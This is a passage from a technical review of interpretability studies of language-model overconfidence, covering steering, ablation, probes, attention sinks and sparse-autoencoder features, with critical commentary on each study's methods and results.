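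Several early MLP blocks that ranked highly in Llama-3.2-3B had no effect when replaced individually. Zhao and colleagues interpret them as relays that pass information on. But the test made changes only at the last token, so it would miss anything these blocks do at the answer tokens. Testing at the last token also favours late layers, because blocks there write almost directly to the logits that TSLD measures.

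Nine of the ten components for Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA are whole MLP blocks, though the researchers call the set compact. Those nine are a quarter of the model's MLP blocks, and each has thousands of neurons. The ten components' effects also overlap. Replacing them one at a time lowered TSLD by amounts that add up to about 20.3, while replacing all ten together lowered it by 8.5.

### Mean ablation and steering

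Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of lowering stated confidence through the top ten components. Both change only the last token, after the model has given its answer, so accuracy stays the same.

Mean ablation overwrites each component's output with a fixed vector, the average of its outputs in the swapped conversations. Steering subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the average difference between the two conversations:

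$$\hat h = h - \alpha v, \qquad v = \mathrm{mean}\left(h^{\text{own}} - h^{\text{swap}}\right).$$

Mean ablation makes each of the ten components give the same output for every question. Steering shifts every output by the same amount, so the differences between questions remain. The researchers calculated the averages from a small set of errors and tested both methods on all the questions, including those the models had answered correctly.

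| Model and data | Original ECE | Mean ablation | Best steering result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA | 0.647 | 0.155 | 0.068 |
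| Qwen2.5-7B, NQOpen | 0.626 | 0.615 | 0.109 |

Mean ablation was unreliable. In Llama-3.2-3B it cut ECE by 96.9% on PopQA but by only 3.1% on MMLU. Steering helped in every case, usually most at a strength of 0.5 or 0.6. However, the steering results are the best of several strengths tried on the same questions, so they somewhat overstate how well the method works.

Confidence ratings can also become less informative even when ECE is low. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Unlike ECE, it penalises ratings that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Steering Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA at a strength of 0.5 gave an ECE of 0.063 and a Brier score of 0.146. At 0.6, ECE improved to 0.020 but the Brier score worsened to 0.161. Mean ablation also gave a Brier score of 0.161. For comparison,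 a model that is right 20% of the time and always states a confidence of 20% has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. The stronger interventions may similarly have produced nearly the same rating for every question. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which would show whether they did.

Platt scaling, a simple adjustment to the output, worked even better than steering. It fits a two-parameter curve that converts stated confidence into a probability of being right. In the four comparisons that Zhao and colleagues report, its ECE was 0.008 to 0.036, always lower than the best steering result. Temperature scaling did worse than steering in three of the four. The researchers say they aimed to complement such methods, and they treat the fall in ECE from steering as further evidence that the components cause overconfidence. But the ratings were so inflated that almost any cut would have reduced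 ECE. A comparison with equally large changes to other components would have made the evidence stronger.

### When stated confidence forms

These experiments intervene at the last token before the rating, but the model may have assessed its answer earlier. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, all at Google, tested this in the company's open model Gemma 3 27B. They focused on two tokens: the newline right after the answer, which comes before the request for a rating, and the colon right before the rating itself. If the model worked out its confidence only on request, changing the activations at the newline should not affect the rating.

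When the researchers steered the model by adding directions associated with high or low confidence to its hidden state, its stated confidence clearly rose or fell accordingly. Steering worked best in layers 21 to 25 at the newline and in layers 30 to 35 at the colon. It had no effect at the token just after the newline.

Copying the newline's hidden state from a question answered with low confidence to one answered with high confidence lowered the confidence rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect, so the newline's state contains more than the content of the answer.

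Kumaran and colleagues traced the route by stopping certain tokens from attending to others in a short prompt that asks for a rating from 0 to 9. Preventing the colon from attending to the newline changed up to 21% of ratings, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing it from attending to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. The newline took information from the answer's tokens in layers 22 to 28. With a longer prompt, preventing the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the many tokens between them.

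This suggests that Gemma 3 forms an assessment as soon as it finishes the answer and retrieves it later. Many of the late MLP blocks in the Qwen models may likewise retrieve or convert an assessment instead of creating it, though the models and methods differ. Gemma 3's assessment also reflects more than token confidence. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the newline's activations at layer 40 explained 38%.

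Stated confidence also seems partly separate from the model's information about whether it will be right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one linear probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B solves a problem and another to predict its stated confidence. Both probes worked, but their directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer.

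The researchers then used the accuracy probe, which indicated which problems were hard, to set a confidence target for each mathematics problem, and steered the model's stated confidence towards it. This reduced ECE from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral-7B and from 36.0% to 10.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Rescaling attention heads when a probe detects an error

Steering the model by the same amount on every question also lowers its confidence in right answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, tried to avoid this with probe-conditioned head intervention, which acts only when a probe predicts an error. They had Qwen3-4B solve mathematics problems and fill in a form with its reasoning, its answer and whether it was confident. The model answered "yes" to the confidence question on 97.5% of 5,000 test problems.

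The probe reads the hidden state after layer 18, at a token between the answer and the "yes" or "no". It was trained on separate problems to estimate the probability $p$ that a "yes" accompanies a wrong answer. If $p$ is at least 0.5, the method rescales the output $z_h$ of each head in layers 19 to 22:

$$z_h' = \bigl(1 + (g_h - 1)\,p\bigr)\,z_h.$$

The method changes nothing when $p$ is below 0.5. Each of the 128 heads has its own learned factor $g_h$. With a factor of 0 and a $p$ of 0.8, for example, the head keeps 20% of its output. The factors were trained to turn wrong "yes" ratings into "no" while preserving right ones, with a penalty that keeps most factors near 1. A factor above 1 amplifies a head, so the method does not depend on overconfidence coming from excessively large outputs.

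Li and colleagues tried the method at the last token before the rating and, separately, at the five tokens before that one together.

| Model and version | ECE | AUROC | Wrong "yes" changed to "no" | Right "yes" changed to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 21.9% | 0.665 | – | – |
| Last token | 11.7% | 0.903 | 82.2% | 10.8% |
| Five earlier tokens | 9.2% | 0.911 | 63.3% | 5.1% |
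| Gemma3-4B, original | 26.3% | 0.768 | – | – |
| Last token | 16.9% | 0.817 | 52.5% | 11.6% |
| Five earlier tokens | 23.6% | 0.821 | 9.5% | 0.7% |

If Qwen3-4B said "yes" to 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, the last-token version would change its rating of about 16 of the wrong answers and 9 of the right ones. The five-token version would change about 13 and 4. Which version is better depends on how harmful it is to trust a wrong answer compared with doubting a right one.

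Unlike a uniform reduction in confidence, this method greatly improved AUROC in Qwen3-4B. Most of the improvement probably comes from the probe, which adds information about each answer that the original rating did not use. Li and colleagues don't compare the method with writing "no" whenever the probe predicts an error. Their results show that these heads can change the rating, but not that they caused the model's overconfidence.

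The effect of rescaling heads also depended on what the token could attend to in later layers. At the second of the five earlier tokens, rescaling alone corrected only 0.2% of wrong "yes" ratings in Qwen3-4B. It corrected 80.6% when the researchers also stopped that token, after layer 18, from attending to the model's reasoning and answer. The attention restriction alone corrected 1.0%. One explanation is that the token otherwise picks up enough information from the reasoning and answer to undo the change.

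### CoCHI and token confidence

CoCHI (Class-oriented Causal Head Intervention) permanently switches off a few attention heads to change token confidence. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions. The researchers sorted a small sample of answers, typically fewer than 50, into four classes by whether the answer was right and whether its confidence was at least 0.5.

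For each class, the method multiplies every head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to reproduce the model's own answers. One round of training rewards closed gates, so a gate stays open only if the head is needed to reproduce those answers. A second round rewards open gates and closes only those whose heads interfere with reproducing the answers. A head whose gate stays at 0.5 or above in both rounds counts as "facilitating" for that class.

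The candidates for removal are the heads that facilitate confident wrong answers and those that don't facilitate confident right ones. CoCHI ranks the candidates by the larger of their two gate values and zeroes the outputs of the top six to eight for all questions. The table compares the ECE of CoCHI and temperature scaling on MMLU and MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions.

| Model | MMLU, temperature scaling | MMLU, CoCHI | MedMCQA, temperature scaling | MedMCQA, CoCHI |
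|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.066 | 0.060 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.057 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.090 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.038 |

CoCHI did better in all six comparisons, though the advantage on MMLU was small. Accuracy was similar or slightly higher in most cases, but it varied widely for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, with a mean of 61.2% and a reported spread of 6.3 percentage points. The main comparison has no results for the unmodified models, so it doesn't show how much of their overconfidence CoCHI removed. In a separate comparison with the unmodified model, CoCHI improved calibration less on confident errors, its main target, than on correct answers with low confidence.

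There is little evidence that the heads Ren and colleagues identified as facilitating confident wrong answers are specific to those errors. When they switched off only these heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B, accuracy on MMLU fell to 20.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The heads must also contribute to right answers, and the selection rule does not exclude heads that contribute to both.

The rule may not depend much on confidence either. With four options, the chosen one always has a probability of at least 0.25, so a threshold of 0.2 puts every answer in a high-confidence class. Yet ECE was 0.056 with that threshold and 0.049 with the usual threshold of 0.5, a difference within the variation between runs.

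Ren and colleagues also tested removing random heads, which reduced accuracy to 21.1% and raised ECE to 0.433. The random set was probably as large as one of the broader masks in the same comparison, because LLaMA-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and removing six to eight at random would rarely do so much damage. The result therefore may not strongly support the selection rule. A fairer control would remove the same number of heads as CoCHI does, from the same layers.

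### Large effects without large activations

None of these methods selects components for having large activations. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report activation sizes, and CoCHI ranks heads by trained gates. A component with ordinary activations can strongly affect confidence if its output points in a direction that influences the rating.

Attribution patching would overlook many extreme activations, because it multiplies a gradient by the difference in activation between two conversations. An activation of 2,000 that is the same in both conversations scores zero, while one that rises from 0.2 to 0.5 scores 3 if the gradient is 10. A massive activation that barely changes between questions would therefore score close to zero, even if the model could not produce a sensible rating without it.

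The evidence from Gemma 3 27B is more direct. Kumaran and colleagues checked how far their interventions moved the hidden state and found that the shifts stayed within the normal variation between questions, so changing the model's stated confidence did not require extreme values.

Miao and Ungar found that when a prompt asks Qwen2.5-7B both to rate its confidence and to solve the problem, the directions for stated confidence and accuracy are partly opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They speculate that hard problems produce "high-magnitude activations" linked to effort, which the model treats as engagement, and that this raises its confidence. They did not measure or clip such activations. They also describe taking activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any of its solution, so the negative similarity cannot reflect effort spent writing it.

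A direct test could start with the MLP blocks that Zhao and colleagues identified. An experimenter would clip only the neurons whose activations are larger on wrong answers than on equally confident right answers, then compare the effect with that of an equally large change to ordinary neurons in the same blocks.

### Answer ownership, chat format and training

A model's confidence can change even when the question and answer stay the same. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models an answer to a multiple-choice question, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. They tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and asked about each of the four options in turn.

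On MMLU, the models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. The gap averaged 26.8 percentage points when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high", and 18.1 points when they gave a percentage. A third method, which uses the probability of the word "true" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct, showed a gap of 15.8 points. For phrases, the gap ranged from 2.5 points in Llama 3.1 70B to 46.1 points in Qwen3 30B. GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, had gaps of 7.6 to 22.2 points across the three methods.

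The bias affected right and wrong answers alike. Presenting answers as the user's reduced ECE by 0.261 on average for phrases, partly because of how the test was designed. Only one of the four options is right, so average accuracy is 25%, while the models' ratings for the four options added up to well over 100%. Any change that lowered all the ratings would have improved ECE. The wording also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other.

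These results complicate what "own answer" means in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. Their substitute answers also appeared as the model's earlier reply, yet confidence fell, so the chat format alone cannot explain the drop. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues kept the answer the same and changed who appeared to have given it. Confidence therefore seems to depend both on whether the model would have produced the answer and on whose message contains it. Applying attribution patching to the second comparison would show whether the same MLP blocks respond to both factors.

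Instruction tuning affects token confidence more than chat formatting does. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared each base model, which is trained only to predict text, with its instruction-tuned version. They ran the tuned version with and without the chat template, the markers that separate user and assistant messages.

| Version | Average ECE of option probabilities on MMLU |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.062 |
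| Instruction-tuned, no chat template | 0.193 |
| Instruction-tuned, with chat template | 0.220 |

When models stated their confidence as a percentage, instruction tuning worsened calibration in all six, and adding the chat template worsened it further in four. One possible reason is that the reward models that guide part of this training favour confident responses whether or not they are correct, a finding Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite from Leng and colleagues.

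Post-training may strengthen a tendency that the base model already has. Miao and Ungar took a confidence direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted it from the hidden state of the instruction-tuned version, which reduced average stated confidence from 87.8% to 11.4%. The direction clearly still affects stated confidence after post-training. But they derived it from prompts that told the base model how confident to be, so it may reflect how the model follows such instructions more than how it judges an answer. The subtracted vector was also three-quarters as long as a typical hidden state, a much larger change than post-training would have had to make.

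## Detecting wrong answers after activations are normalised or selected

The components that changed stated confidence in the experiments above did not need unusually large activations. Researchers can also test whether size matters by training probes to detect wrong answers. If the information about errors lies in extreme values, a probe should do worse once every neuron is put on the same scale, and it should do better with carefully selected neurons than with random ones.

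These studies report up to three outcomes: a probe detects wrong answers, an intervention changes the model's confidence, or an intervention improves the answers. None of these implies the others. Most of the studies call any wrong answer a "hallucination", even if the model was unsure, so their detectors find wrong answers, but not necessarily overconfident ones.

### Raw activations and contribution scores

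*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) collected about 21,000 answers to medical questions from each of four open models. BioMistral-7B, Meditron-7B and PMC-LLaMA-7B had extra training on medical text, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a general model. At every layer, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on MLP activations from the point where the model begins its answer, to separate wrong answers from right ones. They report the best layer for each model.

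All four models have gated MLP blocks. The paper's "raw" value $r_j$ for neuron $j$ is the output of the gate after the non-linear function, before the block multiplies it by the neuron's second number, $u_j$. The normalised contribution score uses both:

$$c_j = \frac{|r_j u_j|\,\lVert w_j\rVert}{\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)\rVert},$$

where $w_j$ is the neuron's column of the output matrix. The numerator is the length of the vector that the neuron adds to the hidden state, and the denominator is the length of the block's whole output. If the activation is 3, the column has length 2 and the output has length 12, the score is 0.5. Doubling every activation in the block leaves it at 0.5. The version in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) omits the division, so there the score would double.

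Normalising the activations made almost no difference to how well the probes detected wrong answers. The AUROC of probes on raw values and on contribution scores differed by at most 0.003 in seven of eight comparisons, and by 0.005 in the eighth, in Meditron.

This is weaker evidence against extreme values than it seems, because the probe received standardised inputs in both cases. Standardising subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If one neuron averages 500 with a standard deviation of 5, and another averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, activations of 510 and 0.3 both become 2. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains why inputs are standardised. Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, and a channel that varies widely needs only a small weight to influence the result, so without standardising, the penalty would have little effect on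 it.

The results therefore show that a probe can detect wrong answers without information about which neurons typically have large activations. They provide less evidence about input-dependent extremes, because the probe still receives a value of 10 when an activation is ten standard deviations above its neuron's mean. Retraining the probe on standardised values clipped at, say, 3 would show how much it relies on these extremes, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

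### Top-ranked, random and sparsely selected neurons

Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each one separates wrong answers from right ones on its own. If there are $n_1$ wrong and $n_0$ right answers, and $R_j$ is the sum of the wrong answers' ranks when all answers are sorted by the activation of neuron $j$, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_j = \frac{R_j - n_1(n_1+1)/2}{n_1 n_0}, \qquad \mathrm{score}_j = \max(\mathrm{AUROC}_j,\, 1-\mathrm{AUROC}_j).$$

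The maximum treats neurons the same whether their activations are higher or lower on wrong answers. Suppose a neuron's activations are 5 and 900 on two wrong answers, and 3 and 4 on two right ones. The ranks of the wrong answers add up to 7, so the AUROC is (7 − 3)/4 = 1. Replacing the 900 with a 6 would leave the AUROC at 1, so a neuron can rank highly without having extreme activations.

The researchers compared the top-ranked neurons with random groups and with a sparse probe. This probe starts with every neuron in the layer and has an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and pushes many weights to exactly zero. It selects the neurons whose weights are not zero.

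| Model | Top-ranked neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Sparse probe (neurons kept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.804 (3,806) |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.800 (1,619) |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.766 (1,767) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.854 (3,046) |

Selection helped mainly in groups of fewer than about 50 neurons. With about 300 neurons, random groups did as well as selected ones. AUROC peaked at 300 to 750 neurons and then fell. The cause was probably overfitting, since a probe on a whole layer has to fit 11,008 or 14,336 weights from about 17,000 answers.

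Only one to four of the 50 neurons that ranked highest by raw value were also among the top 50 by contribution score, although the two measures led to equally good probes. Many neurons evidently contain overlapping information, so a good detector doesn't need any particular one.

This differs from the result in *H-Neurons* (2025), which used an L1 penalty to find "hallucination-associated neurons" in six models and reported that they usually make up less than 0.1% of all neurons. The counts aren't directly comparable. The 3,046 neurons that the sparse probe kept in Llama-3.1-8B are 21% of one layer but only 0.7% of the model's MLP neurons, and a stronger penalty would have kept fewer.

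A small selection also doesn't prove that only a few neurons carry the information. If two neurons always have the same activation, an L1 probe may keep one and drop the other. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) repeated the *H-Neurons* procedure and confirmed that the selected neurons predict wrong answers well. But its tests indicate that the procedure picks representatives from groups of correlated neurons, and no neuron was selected on all three of its question sets.

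### Recognising the dataset instead of the error

The probes on medical questions may have partly learned to recognise the type of question. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. Meditron was wrong on 74% of the medical board exam questions in MedQA, but on only 5% of the automatically generated biomedical research questions in PubMedQA-artificial. A probe that recognised a board exam question could predict an error without any information about the answer.

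The paper's counts are enough to calculate how well this would work. The second column below gives the AUROC from scoring each question only by its dataset's error rate. The last two columns are for probes trained and tested within a single exam dataset, where this shortcut is not available.

| Model | Dataset alone | Probe, all datasets | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
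| BioMistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

In Meditron and PMC-LLaMA, the pooled probe is barely better than predicting from the dataset alone, and within the exam sets it is only moderately better than guessing. But in Llama-3.1-8B, the probe works well within each exam set. Within the two PubMedQA sets, AUROC ranges from 0.72 to 0.97 across the four models.

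The shortcut also affects the comparison of neurons. Almost any few hundred neurons would probably be enough to distinguish an exam question from one about a research abstract, so random groups may have succeeded partly because this is easy. Repeating the selection test on MedMCQA alone for Llama-3.1-8B would show more clearly whether the choice of neurons matters.

Token confidence has a similar problem. In PMC-LLaMA, a score that treats low token probability as a sign of error had an AUROC of 0.266, which means that wrong answers tended to have higher token probabilities than right ones. The question format, rather than severe overconfidence, may explain this. Exam questions accounted for 94% of the model's wrong answers and 45% of its right ones, and the model may assign higher probabilities to answers in the exam format.

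The study detects incorrect answers rather than overconfident ones, because its labels do not account for the model's confidence. The low expected calibration error reported, 0.020 to 0.040, measures the calibration of the probe, not of the models.

### Activation entropy and attention sinks

Other detectors measure how concentrated a model's activations or attention are. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What are Models Thinking about?*, calculated an entropy for the MLP activations $a_j$ of each token and layer:

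$$S = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j, \qquad p_j = \frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}.$$

Four equal activations give an entropy of 1.39, while activations of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 0.17. The paper also calls this measure activation sharpness, and suggests that low entropy could indicate overconfidence in certain tokens and lead to hallucination. The formula assumes positive activations, but GELU, the activation function the paper describes, can give negative values, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles them.

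Wang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B on HaluEval, a benchmark for factual errors, and on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. Activation sharpness followed nearly the same curve across layers for false and factual output, and was a poor input for a classifier. The table gives the classifier's accuracy. Guessing would score about 0.5 on HaluEval, since the results imply roughly equal numbers of false and factual examples there.

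| Input | Llama-2-7B, HaluEval | Llama-2-7B, news | Vicuna-7B, HaluEval | Vicuna-7B, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation entropy | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Attention entropy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Last hidden state | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |

The hidden state contained much more information about errors than activation entropy did. One likely reason is that entropy ignores which neuron has which activation. Activations of (97, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 97, 1, 1) have the same entropy but can support different answers. The labels again mark false output regardless of the model's confidence, so the experiment did not directly test the suggested link with overconfidence.

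Extreme attention weights gave better results. SinkProbe, a detector by Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, uses a "sink score" for every token in every attention head:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{T-i}\sum_{u=i}^{T} A_{u,i}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $A_{u,i}$ is the attention from token $u$ to token $i$, so the score is roughly the average attention that token $i$ receives from itself and later tokens. SinkProbe keeps the $k$ highest scores in each head, joins them into one list and trains a logistic regression classifier on it. The list records which head each score came from but not which token.

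Binkowski and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, with results from 0.757 to 0.896. Its lead was often small. For Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.789 on NQ-Open, compared with 0.787 for the next-best method, though its lead was larger on mathematical word problems (0.879 compared with 0.838). All the competing methods also used attention, so the experiment doesn't show whether sinks can help detect errors that methods using token probabilities or hidden states would miss.

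A sparse version of the classifier kept only 1% to 4% of the scores. The highest-ranked sink in a head was nearly always in the prompt, typically the beginning-of-sequence token. Lower-ranked sinks were more often in the generated answer, especially in mathematics. Adding the second to fifth sinks clearly improved detection. Most top sinks were special tokens, spaces, punctuation or answer-format markers.

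SinkProbe does not use the norms of value vectors, although a sink's effect depends on them. The researchers therefore examined the tokens that mattered most to the classifier, and concluded that it relies mainly on sinks whose value vectors have large norms. This seems to conflict with the finding that sinks have unusually small value vectors, but the sinks that help detection may be a different subset, perhaps among those in the answer.

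The evidence for the conclusion is limited to a plot for Llama-3.2-3B on two datasets, which shows how much larger the norms of attention outputs were on wrong answers. In the middle layers, this difference peaked at about the same depth as the classifier's weights, but in some other layers the two diverged. The norms of attention outputs also depend on the attention weights, so the plot does not isolate the norms of value vectors. Binkowski and colleagues describe the link as correlational and suggest changing sinks directly in future work.

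The two studies also report opposite effects. Binkowski and colleagues associate wrong answers with attention that concentrates on a few uninformative tokens, whereas Wang and colleagues found more dispersed attention in false output. The two patterns could occur in different heads. SinkProbe can handle this because it gives each head its own weight, which can be positive or negative. Averaging over heads would partly cancel opposite effects.

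SinkProbe's labels show only whether an answer was wrong. In most datasets, another language model, GPT-4.1, judged this by comparing the answer with a reference. The experiment did not measure token confidence or stated confidence, so it does not show that sinks differ when a model is overconfident.

### Features of uncertainty and features of incorrectness

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, compared wrong and right answers given with similar confidence. They used sparse autoencoders to study Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MMLU. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few active "features" from a much larger set. For Llama-3.1-8B, it maps 4,096 channels to 32,768 features at each layer.

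They measured the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the four answer options. Answers in the lowest quarter of entropy counted as confident and those in the highest quarter as uncertain, and the researchers left out the rest. They then made two comparisons for each feature:

- between uncertain right answers and confident right answers, to find features of uncertainty;
- between confident wrong answers and confident right answers, to find features of incorrectness.

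The paper calls features that were higher in only the first comparison "pure uncertainty" features, those higher in only the second "pure incorrectness" features, and those higher in both "confounded" features. Llama-3.1-8B had 700 pure uncertainty features, 255 pure incorrectness features and 102 confounded features.

The second comparison comes closer to testing overconfidence than any of the detectors above, but even within the most confident quarter of answers, the wrong ones could have been less certain than the right ones.

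To test what the features do, Patel and colleagues set them to zero at the last token and applied the resulting change to the hidden state. Suppressing one pure uncertainty feature in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy by 10.21 percentage points. Suppressing pure incorrectness features had little effect. Accuracy barely changed for 68% of the 137 tested in this model, and entropy changed by only 0.001 on average.

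Some of these pure incorrectness features may be false positives. The researchers tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some would pass by chance, and suppressing these would probably also do nothing. As a group, the pure incorrectness features predicted errors hardly better than guessing. When the researchers split answers at the median entropy instead of using the lowest and highest quarters, only 7.5% of the pure incorrectness features in Llama-3.1-8B stayed in that category, and most became confounded.

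Suppressing confounded features had a much larger effect. The researchers first suppressed each feature separately on half of the questions and kept those whose suppression lowered entropy without reducing accuracy. They then suppressed those features together on the other half. The control used the same number of randomly chosen active features per layer and the same selection rule.

| Model | Features suppressed | Accuracy | Average entropy |
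|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 61.91% | 0.824 |
| | Random | 61.96% | 0.818 |
| | Confounded | 63.01% | 0.205 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 67.65% | 0.529 |
| | Random | 67.63% | 0.528 |
| | Confounded | 67.85% | 0.278 |

The accuracy gain depended on requiring both conditions. In Llama-3.1-8B, 55 features met both, and suppressing them raised accuracy by 1.10 percentage points. When the researchers required only lower entropy, 31 more features passed, and suppressing all 86 reduced accuracy by 10.78 points.

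Entropy alone is a poor guide to which features to suppress because it doesn't depend on which option is right. Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and A is correct. The entropy is 1.28. Suppressing one feature changes the probabilities to 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, while suppressing another changes them to 0.05, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02. Both lower the entropy to 0.43, so selecting by entropy rates the two features equally, even though suppressing the second makes the model confidently wrong.

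Patel and colleagues describe the fall in entropy as an improvement in output quality, but it probably made the models overconfident. For any set of probabilities with entropy $H$ in natural units, the largest probability satisfies

$$1 - p_{\max} \le \frac{H}{2\ln 2}.$$

An average entropy of 0.205 therefore requires an average confidence of at least 85%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy was 63% after the intervention, so it was overconfident by at least 22 percentage points. The same calculation gives at least 12 points for Gemma-2-9B. The paper doesn't report calibration before or after the intervention.

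Confounded features were more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones, yet suppressing them made the model more certain overall. They seem to lower confidence, as some entropy neurons do. This is also evidence against assuming that whatever is more active on confident errors must be producing the confidence. However, the paper gives averages over all questions, so the effect on confident errors could be different.

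Three confounded features from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.805 of output entropy. Patel and colleagues used these features to decide which questions the model should answer. When it answered only the 53% of questions it was predicted most likely to get right, accuracy rose from 62% to 81%. Abstaining doesn't correct any answers or change the model's confidence, and given the AUROC figures, output entropy might have worked just as well.

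### Attempts to correct the answers

A signal that reveals errors could in principle also help to correct them. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this by steering their four medical question-answering models on a held-out fifth of the data. They steered using the neurons with the highest contribution scores, the direction along which activations varied most, or the direction between the average activations for wrong and right answers. As controls, they used random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero.

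The selected neurons changed the paper's measure of model output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% confidence interval for the difference (−0.0002 to 0.0096) included zero. Stronger steering did not produce more right answers, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests. Some of those tests had little chance of detecting an advantage because they included few wrong answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 wrong answers on PubMedQA-artificial, so about 18 would have been in the test portion.

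The probe therefore worked in at least some models and datasets, but steering did not reliably improve the answers. The paper doesn't report how steering changed the models' confidence in right and wrong answers, so it could have affected overconfidence without changing accuracy.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* partly contradicts this result. It found that suppressing the selected neurons shifted accuracy more than suppressing random ones, over 500 evaluation questions and five random seeds. Some of the difference may be because the *H-Neurons* procedure selects neurons from all layers, while Vankadaru and colleagues changed mainly the layer with the best probe. A shift in accuracy shows that the neurons affect answers, but it is not necessarily an improvement.

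In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on seven models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They used 500 TriviaQA questions and trained probes on hidden states from just before the answer and from its first few tokens. To steer the models, they took the difference between the average hidden states for wrong and right answers and added a multiple of it just before the answer began, trying three strengths in each direction.

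Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength. The probes were only moderately accurate, with AUROCs of 0.583 to 0.726. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, the model's token confidence detected wrong answers better than the probe did, with an AUROC 0.023 to 0.101 higher. (The abstract gives the largest gap as 0.157, but the results table gives 0.101.) The labels mark whether answers were wrong, and Roy and colleagues do not report whether steering changed confidence.

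The study argues that probes still have an advantage because they work before the model writes anything. In Pythia-1.4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.663 just before the answer and 0.580 four tokens later. However, the probabilities for the first answer token are also available before the model outputs it, so token confidence could give an early warning too. The study did not test this, as its confidence score used the whole answer.

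A correction rate of exactly zero is surprising. Even an unrelated disturbance should occasionally correct a wrong answer, as clipping did in one sample when it produced Clare Torry's name. The steering may have been too weak to change most answers, or so strong that it ruined them. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed or how many right ones became wrong. Those numbers would help to distinguish these possibilities.

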